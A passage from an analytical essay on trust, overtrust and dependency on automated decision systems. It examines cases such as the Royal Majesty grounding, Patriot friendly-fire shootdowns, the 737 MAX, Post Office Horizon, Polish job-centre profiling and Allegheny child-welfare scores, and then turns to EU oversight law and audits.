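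The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, they should by then have differed by around 14 miles. NTSB investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty and concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems. The chief officer may have remembered what he expected to see, like the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's experiment who remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed.

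The investigators named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. They suggested that more than three years of reliable service had made a second source of position seem unnecessary. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked without fault.

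This was poorly calibrated trust rather than dependency, because the officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had a working alternative in the same room as the GPS receiver. The design left the failure out of sight where they spent most of their watch, but they could still have found it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) recounts how Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.

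According to MIT Technology Review, the crews saw these classifications as icons on a screen. An icon showed what the computer had concluded, but not how close the decision had been. The crews had two main ways to check a classification. Friendly aircraft were supposed to answer a coded radio signal, and other units could share what their own radars had detected. The Defense Science Board found that the coded signals had worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. It also found that the links between units were inadequate, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

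The board also found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to deliberate. But in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

This ratio affects how much operators should trust a missile icon. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In Iraq, it would have made about four such errors, and if it also recognised all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its missile icons would have been wrong. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one icon in 200 would have been wrong. The same training and software could therefore produce well-calibrated trust in one war and overtrust in another.

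Crews may also have lost some of the skill they needed to question an icon. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied". This resembles deskilling, although the briefing blamed the army's training priorities rather than automation.

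It is unclear from the public record whether the crews trusted the software too much. The board published only a summary of its classified report, and noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. A sceptical operator would have had few ways to check whether an icon was correct in the time available, and might have been hit by a missile if she waited, so she would have been nearly dependent on the software whatever she thought of it.

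The army had more opportunity to act on evidence because its exercises had already exposed the problem with the coded signals. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended giving operators more control over the system, but this would help only if they had better evidence, because an operator with the same icon and the same unreliable signal would have little basis for overruling the software.

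### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it moved the engines to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft fly like older 737s and spare airlines the cost of extensive retraining. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

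*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes how false sensor readings caused MCAS to force two aircraft into repeated dives. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed a few months later, and no one survived.

Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the Lion Air pilots could feel the nose dropping but could not suspect MCAS as the cause. They might have trusted the aircraft as a whole, but opacity prevented them from forming any trust or distrust of MCAS in particular. MCAS gave them no advice and moved the controls itself, so they did not rely on it in the sense of acting on its output. Their lives still depended on it, but that dependency had not developed from trust.

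Knowing about MCAS would not necessarily have been enough. After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation authority warned pilots about the symptoms and told them which procedure to use, but this did not prevent the second crash. Yet the day before the first crash, a different crew had met the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely without knowing about MCAS, by switching off the motor that adjusts the tail.

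Only the people who built and approved MCAS could have trusted it too much. Christianson and colleagues argue that Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and that the regulator trusted Boeing's assurances. They also blame "erroneous code", but this is doubtful because, on their own description, the software responded to a false reading much as it would have responded to a true one. Testing the program against its specification could have missed the problem, because the specification allowed a faulty sensor to put the aircraft into a dive.

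### Post Office Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as their own businesses, had to use it. Defects in the software made it appear that money was missing. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and others lost their savings or their standing in their communities.

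A sub-postmaster had to compare the cash and stock in her branch with the amount Horizon calculated should be there. Suppose Horizon's figure was £30,000 and she counted £26,000. The £4,000 difference could come from theft, a mistake at the counter or a software error. She could count the cash again, but that would check only her own figure. To show that Horizon's figure was wrong, she needed detailed records of how the system had processed each transaction, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled access to them.

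The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and this presumption was very hard for a sub-postmaster to overcome without the data. Her suspicion was some evidence against Horizon, but the court could just as easily attribute a shortfall to her dishonesty.

Many sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's figures, so overtrust cannot explain why they relied on it. They depended on the system despite distrusting it because they could not run a branch without it, and the Post Office could demand money from them based on its output. Repeated unexplained shortfalls could change a sub-postmaster's opinion of Horizon, but she still had no other accounting system to use.

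The Post Office's reasons for continuing to accept the figures are less clear. In July 2025 a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry found that senior managers should have known that Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. An organisation may depend on software it cannot assess, but if it suppresses evidence of faults, it is protecting itself rather than trusting or depending on the software.

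Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the executives knew and when. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) includes this question in its list of issues. Williams left it for the rest of his report, which he had not published when he issued his *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), an article on a journalist's website, attributes much of the delay to letters that give people a chance to respond to planned criticism.

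The same article shows how slow the correction was. The Post Office began prosecuting people with Horizon data in about 2000, the sub-postmasters won their case in the High Court in 2019, and courts quashed the first convictions in 2020. By 30 September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

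Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which was in use between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd reports that the consultancy Kroll examined Capture and concluded in 2024 that it was also likely to have been faulty.

### Different kinds of opacity

The four groups of users lacked different things, so no single remedy would have helped them all. A loud alarm could have given the Royal Majesty's officers the information they needed, because they already knew what a lost GPS signal meant. An alarm labelled "MCAS" would have meant little to the Lion Air pilots unless someone had first explained the function. The sub-postmasters needed access to data, an expert who could examine it and a court prepared to doubt the Post Office. The Patriot crews probably needed several improvements at once, including displays that showed more than a conclusion, training for a sky full of friendly aircraft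 and reliable reports from other units.

Hidden mode changes and undocumented functions deprive users of evidence they could act on immediately. The master of the Royal Majesty, for example, ordered a hard turn as soon as he realised where the ship was, but it was too late. Withholding data also prevents users who already suspect a system from convincing anyone else, which can keep people dependent for years on a system they distrust.

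These cases also differ from the one that worries Koskinen, in which nobody understands a system. Engineers could explain why the Royal Majesty's autopilot followed a false position and why MCAS pushed the nose down. On the ship, the makers of the GPS receiver and the autopilot each understood their own product, but the combination was opaque to both until the accident. The receiver's maker assumed that other equipment would read its warning that the data were invalid, while the autopilot's maker assumed that a GPS receiver would never send dead-reckoning positions.

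None of the cases clearly shows opacity turning calibrated trust into dependency. The ship's officers trusted their system too much but could have checked it, and many of the sub-postmasters depended on theirs without trusting it. The Patriot crews may come closest, since they had been trained to trust software they could hardly question in combat, but too little is known about what they thought at the time to be sure.

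### The limits of accident evidence

Accident reports describe failures but seldom the occasions when people prevented them. Imagine that the GPS signal fails on 100 ships and that 90 crews notice the warning in small letters on the receiver. Of the other ten ships, nine return to port safely and one runs aground. Investigators would report only on the ship that ran aground, although most crews had seen the warning. The manufacturer of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had sold 14 of that type, including the Royal Majesty's, to owners of passenger ships. The NTSB report does not record how often officers on the other ships noticed a lost signal.

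The Patriot missile system's 2003 record can look alarming or reassuring, depending on the denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot engagements that year were attacks on friendly aircraft, which is consistent with two aircraft and nine enemy missiles. This is the share of decisions to fire that were wrong. The batteries shot down about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights, which measures the risk to a friendly flight. Neither figure measures how often crews rejected a wrong classification, which researchers would need to know to judge whether the crews deferred to the software.

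Hindsight also makes ignored evidence look more obvious than it was. A reader who knows where the Royal Majesty was will see the missing buoy, the red lights and the pale water as a single pattern. The officers encountered these signs over more than three hours and across a change of watch, and could find an innocent explanation for each. NTSB investigators allowed for this when they considered radio calls from fishing boats that had seen a cruise ship in the wrong place. They thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded, because the calls gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was, conveyed no urgency and came amid conversation in Portuguese.

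The investigators were harsher about the missing buoy, and this criticism depends less on hindsight. The second officer testified that he had seen the buoys both by eye and on radar on earlier voyages, so he had reason at the time to find this one's absence strange. Evidence of what people normally saw and did helps protect against hindsight, but investigators can't always get it.

Investigators also choose which causes to emphasise. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticises the board for stressing automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics", meaning ordinary seamanship. The criticism goes too far, since the board's analysis discusses poor watchkeeping at length and its statement of probable cause includes the second officer's inaction. Still, a careless officer might have missed the same signs on a ship with paper charts, and investigators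 cannot tell from a single grounding how much the automation added to his carelessness.

To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar crews on similar ships with a clearer display. Without one, investigators have to reason about what would have happened otherwise. They can be confident that if the officers had set the depth alarm to 3 metres, it would have sounded before the grounding, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before, because the ship crossed water shallow enough to trigger it. They can only guess whether the second officer would then have changed course. He had already dismissed several reports from his lookouts, and he might have dismissed the alarm as well.

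## Systems in everyday professional use

Records of ordinary work cover the days when nothing went wrong, which accident investigators seldom study. They can also track people for months or years, which few experiments do. But usually nobody knows which of the system's outputs were wrong, so the records show how often people followed the system but not whether they should have.

### Unemployment profiles in Poland

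In 2014 Poland's public employment service began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* explains that a program calculated each profile from 24 pieces of data. Eight of these, such as age and length of unemployment, came from registration, and clerks collected the rest in an interview. About two-thirds of people fell into the second profile, which received the most resources. Around 30% fell into the third, which was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

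The government had intended the program to be advisory, and clerks could reject its result. According to early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the clerks' apparent near-total deference mostly to lack of time, and partly to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned a decision. Neither reason implies that the clerks thought well of the program. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

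A low override rate alone therefore proves neither trust nor dependency. Clerks in very different situations could all reject one profile in 100:

| Why the clerk rejects so few profiles | What would make her reject more |
|---|---|
| She checks them all and finds nearly all of them right | More errors by the program |
| She believes the program is accurate and does not check | News that it makes errors |
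| She cannot tell a right profile from a wrong one | Evidence about individual cases |
| She has no time to consider each case | A smaller caseload |
| She disagrees with many but fears her supervisor | Protection from blame |

The first clerk's trust is calibrated. The second may trust the program too much, but she would respond to bad news about it. The other three may be dependent, because they would keep accepting most profiles even if they heard that the program had gotten worse.

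The first explanation is unlikely in Poland. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the program used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. Careful clerks would probably not have agreed with such a program 99% of the time.

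The count of overrides may also understate the clerks' influence. In the interview, a clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. If she thought someone belonged in a different profile, she could choose answers that produced it, and the record would show that she had accepted the program's result. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have followed the unemployed person's expectations, and clerks could have done this by choosing answers that led to the expected profile.

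Offices also differed in how much weight they gave the computer's result. In many areas the result was in effect the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, identifies four kinds of influence on how clerks oversaw it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected these influences.

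It is unclear how much opacity contributed. The scoring rules were hidden from the public until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained and published them after a dispute that went partly to court. If secrecy discouraged clerks from rejecting profiles, they should have rejected more once they could read the rules, but a rejection rate from the system's early period cannot show whether they did. Clerks who could read the rules would still have lacked time and feared their supervisors.

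### A hidden fault in child-welfare scores

Researchers can learn more from overrides if they know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let them identify such outputs. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combines public records about a family, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child scored at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, the tool flagged the case, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

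The county later discovered that some of the data had reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove a flag.

Staff took the tool into account. Of the cases that should have been flagged according to the corrected scores, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They investigated 57% of the cases it flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others.

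Later events supported many of these decisions. When staff investigated a case in this range whose score was too low, the county later offered services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other cases in the range. These outcomes matter because a corrected score is still only the tool's estimate, and a decision that agrees with it can be wrong.

The staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than flags that were wrong. They investigated more than half of the cases flagged by mistake, a rate only 9 percentage points lower than for flagged cases overall. Some of these cases may have deserved investigation for other reasons, and having to ask a supervisor probably discouraged staff from rejecting a flag.

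The tool gave staff a score without reasons or the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could still recognise errors because they had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Displaying the data might have exposed the fault, but staff might also have trusted the display, stopped opening the records, and so missed more errors. It is unclear whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, since they have never had to work without it.

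This evidence has an important weakness. In a later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) point out that the fault did not occur at random, so the affected cases may have differed from the rest. Their own figures suggest a difference. If staff had disregarded the wrong scores and judged each case from the records, they should have investigated a case with too low a score about as often as a case with the same corrected score and no error. Instead, the published coefficient implies that the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for the cases with too low a score. A low score is unlikely to have alarmed anyone, so these cases probably looked worse in ways that even the corrected score did not capture. Some of what looks like staff detecting the tool's errors may therefore be a response to more worrying calls.

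The later analysis also found a slight tendency toward automation bias when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. This error roughly doubled the estimated odds of an investigation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Like the Polish statistics, the result doesn't distinguish belief in the tool from reluctance to justify a decision to a superior.

Still, the study is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim about opacity. For more than a year, professionals handled real cases with serious consequences using a score whose derivation they could not see. They had other evidence, knew how to use it, and did not follow the score blindly.

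### Endoscopists without their software

Allegheny's staff had kept the skills they learned before the tool arrived. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, examined whether endoscopists keep their skills after detection software has become routine. Endoscopists search the colon for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and the software marks suspicious spots on the video during the procedure. A standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

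Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before AI software became routine and in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The association remained after adjustment for other factors.

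The researchers did not randomly assign centres or doctors to use AI, so the software may not have caused the fall. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, for example by being younger or at lower risk. The rate may also vary with the season or may already have been falling. Similar centres that had not adopted the software would have been a useful comparison.

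Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to waiting for a mark and searched the screen less carefully, a habit that might disappear after a few days without the software. Testing the same doctors again after a month without AI would help to distinguish lost skill from habit.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal. Its search, which ran to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. A replication may exist, because a single author selected the studies and did not aim to find all of them. For now, the evidence for deskilling among doctors who use AI rests largely on one six-month comparison.

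A clinic could still be right to keep the software. In two randomised trials described in the review, similar software raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points when in use. If using it also leaves the rate 6 points below its original level whenever it is switched off, a clinic that gains 9 points would find fewer adenomas overall only if it worked without the software in more than 60% of procedures (9 ÷ 15 = 0.6). For a clinic that gains 14 points, the threshold is 70%. The trials took place in different clinics with different starting rates, so the calculation is only illustrative. But it shows how a system can become hard to give up while it is doing good, because a clinic that withdrew it would do worse than before adopting it, as in the model of a lost alternative.

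This loss, if real, would have little to do with opacity. A mark on the video is among the easier AI outputs to check, because the doctor can look at the spot and decide for herself without knowing how the software works. Disuse, or a habit of waiting for marks, would explain the loss better.

### Trusting people and using machines

Researchers also ask users what they think of a system, because records of use cannot show this. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, some right and some wrong, and talked about where they go for help with their studies.

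The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but used AI more. They avoided asking people because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. AI was always available, and nobody would judge them for a basic question. One student called AI terrible at mathematics but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy and comfortable it is to use. If so, a more accurate or more transparent system would change students' opinion of AI without much changing how often they use it. Several students said citations would make them trust AI answers more, but the study did not measure whether citations would change how they use AI.

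Eight interviews can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. Pal and colleagues also relied on what students said about their habits and did not examine usage logs. Such self-reports may be wrong. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made when using AI were associated with its misleading influence, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them.

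Students can stand in for professionals only in part. A junior doctor on a night shift might also prefer asking software to waking a senior colleague, for the same reasons. But she has a duty to the patient and may be held responsible for a mistake, while a student risks little more than a bad mark. Her hospital may also provide someone whose job is to answer her questions. Embarrassment did not stop most junior physicians in the intensive-care simulation from asking for a second opinion, though asking was easier there than it would be at night on a real ward.

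Employers also decide which systems professionals use, whereas the students could choose their own. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used tools for predicting reoffending despite doubting them did so to protect themselves professionally. The interviews are therefore better evidence that people can use a system without fully trusting it than of why professionals do so.

### When a score becomes the decision

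How much a person's formal approval counts also matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits basing a decision that significantly affects someone solely on automated processing. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, lists the exceptions: the person consents, a contract makes the processing necessary, or a law explicitly allows it.

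SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks with scores that estimate whether a customer will repay a loan. A bank employee formally grants or refuses the loan, but in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority, explains that bank staff systematically followed the score, so the court did not consider their involvement meaningful.

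Under the judgment, what matters is how far a score determines the outcome, not why people follow it. If a bank lets a score settle nearly every application, the score is an automated decision, whether the bank has tested it for years and found it excellent or has never questioned it. An override rate of 1 in 100 is therefore good evidence that a system largely decides, though it does not show whether clerks trust the system. By the same reasoning, the Polish profiles would probably have counted as automated decisions.

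*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. A minimum override rate would be a poor definition, because a bank could meet it by telling staff to reverse a few scores each week. Those reversals would make decisions less accurate without giving any applicant the benefit of a person's judgement.

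Janhonen and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine and connect it to opacity. They argue that if a recommendation depends on more factors than any clinician could assess in a reasonable time, software sold as decision support replaces the clinician's decision. They give the example of a program that classifies a patient as fit to go home because she can have physiotherapy there, although she cannot walk properly and her flat is up several flights of stairs.

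Their standard is too strict for outputs that a clinician can check herself. Their example suggests that less than full understanding would be enough, because a clinician who knew that the program had no information about the patient's home could ask about the stairs.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the system's output or stop the system. As Barot puts it in *Believing or doubting*, oversight has to provide a genuine alternative to the system's output.

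No one has to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet, so there is no record of whether it makes people better at catching errors. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it, since neither instructions nor a course on AI reliably did so in the experiments. Understanding a system's limits is more promising if they are specific enough to show which cases need more attention.

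A legal right to disagree is also of little use if exercising it is dangerous or takes too long. The Polish clerks were allowed to reject a profile, but they lacked the time and feared the consequences. Barot reports research suggesting that people follow a system more closely when they have little time, and notes that diverging can seem risky when an organisation treats the algorithm as responsible for the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, addresses some of these conditions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It calls for explainable decisions, a clear interface, expert operators with suitable intentions, and adequate training and support from their organisations.

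Barot favours arrangements in which the person forms an opinion before the system can influence it. In one, a person and an AI judge the case independently, and a third party settles disagreements, ideally without knowing which opinion came from the machine. This avoids asking someone to overrule a system she may be afraid to contradict. But it requires a second qualified person for every disagreement, and it does not catch mistakes that the person and the AI both make.

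### Audits and validation

Even attentive users cannot learn some things about a system, because they see one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

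These figures and the model's rate of false alarms imply about 66 cases of sepsis in every 1,000 stays. The model would flag 22 of these cases, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. As with other automated aids, a doctor would notice the false alarms more readily than the misses, but an audit can count both.

Such tests can therefore supply evidence that users lack. Testers can run them without knowing how the model works, provided they have its outputs, the outcomes and enough patients. Durán and Formanek regard this kind of record as sufficient grounds for relying on an opaque system, and it can also be grounds for distrust. However, secrecy can prevent such testing. In the Polish case, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues complain that restricted access to algorithms makes it hard to assess their credibility.

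The result of an audit also depends on what it measures. Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 patients to examine a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost and used this as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, so it would have passed an audit that checked only those predictions.

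Testing the model before its introduction would not have revealed the fault in Allegheny County either, because the model worked but the live data did not reach it correctly. The county could find such a fault only by comparing the data in use with the original records, and would have to repeat the comparison because later changes to the database could introduce new faults.

The best evidence for a user comes from trials of people and software working together. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which the radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).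 The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

A radiologist in the Swedish programme has good reason to rely on that system in the way the trial used it, even if she cannot explain any of its outputs. A radiologist elsewhere has less reason to, since her patients, scanners and working methods may differ. Neither can tell from the trial whether a particular output is right, so both still have to look at the mammogram.

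*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that hospitals also monitor their doctors, by recording how often they disagree with AI and testing how well they work without it. The tests would show whether a fall like the one among the Polish endoscopists was real and whether it lasted. Disagreement rates would be informative only if the hospital also recorded who turned out to be right. Otherwise a low rate would be as ambiguous as in the job centres.

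An audit can also lead an organisation to give up a system that its staff still follow. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data to use. The court did not object that the profiles were inaccurate. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. Clerks had accepted about 99% of its results, at least in the early period, but the state was able to do without it, though this took about five years.
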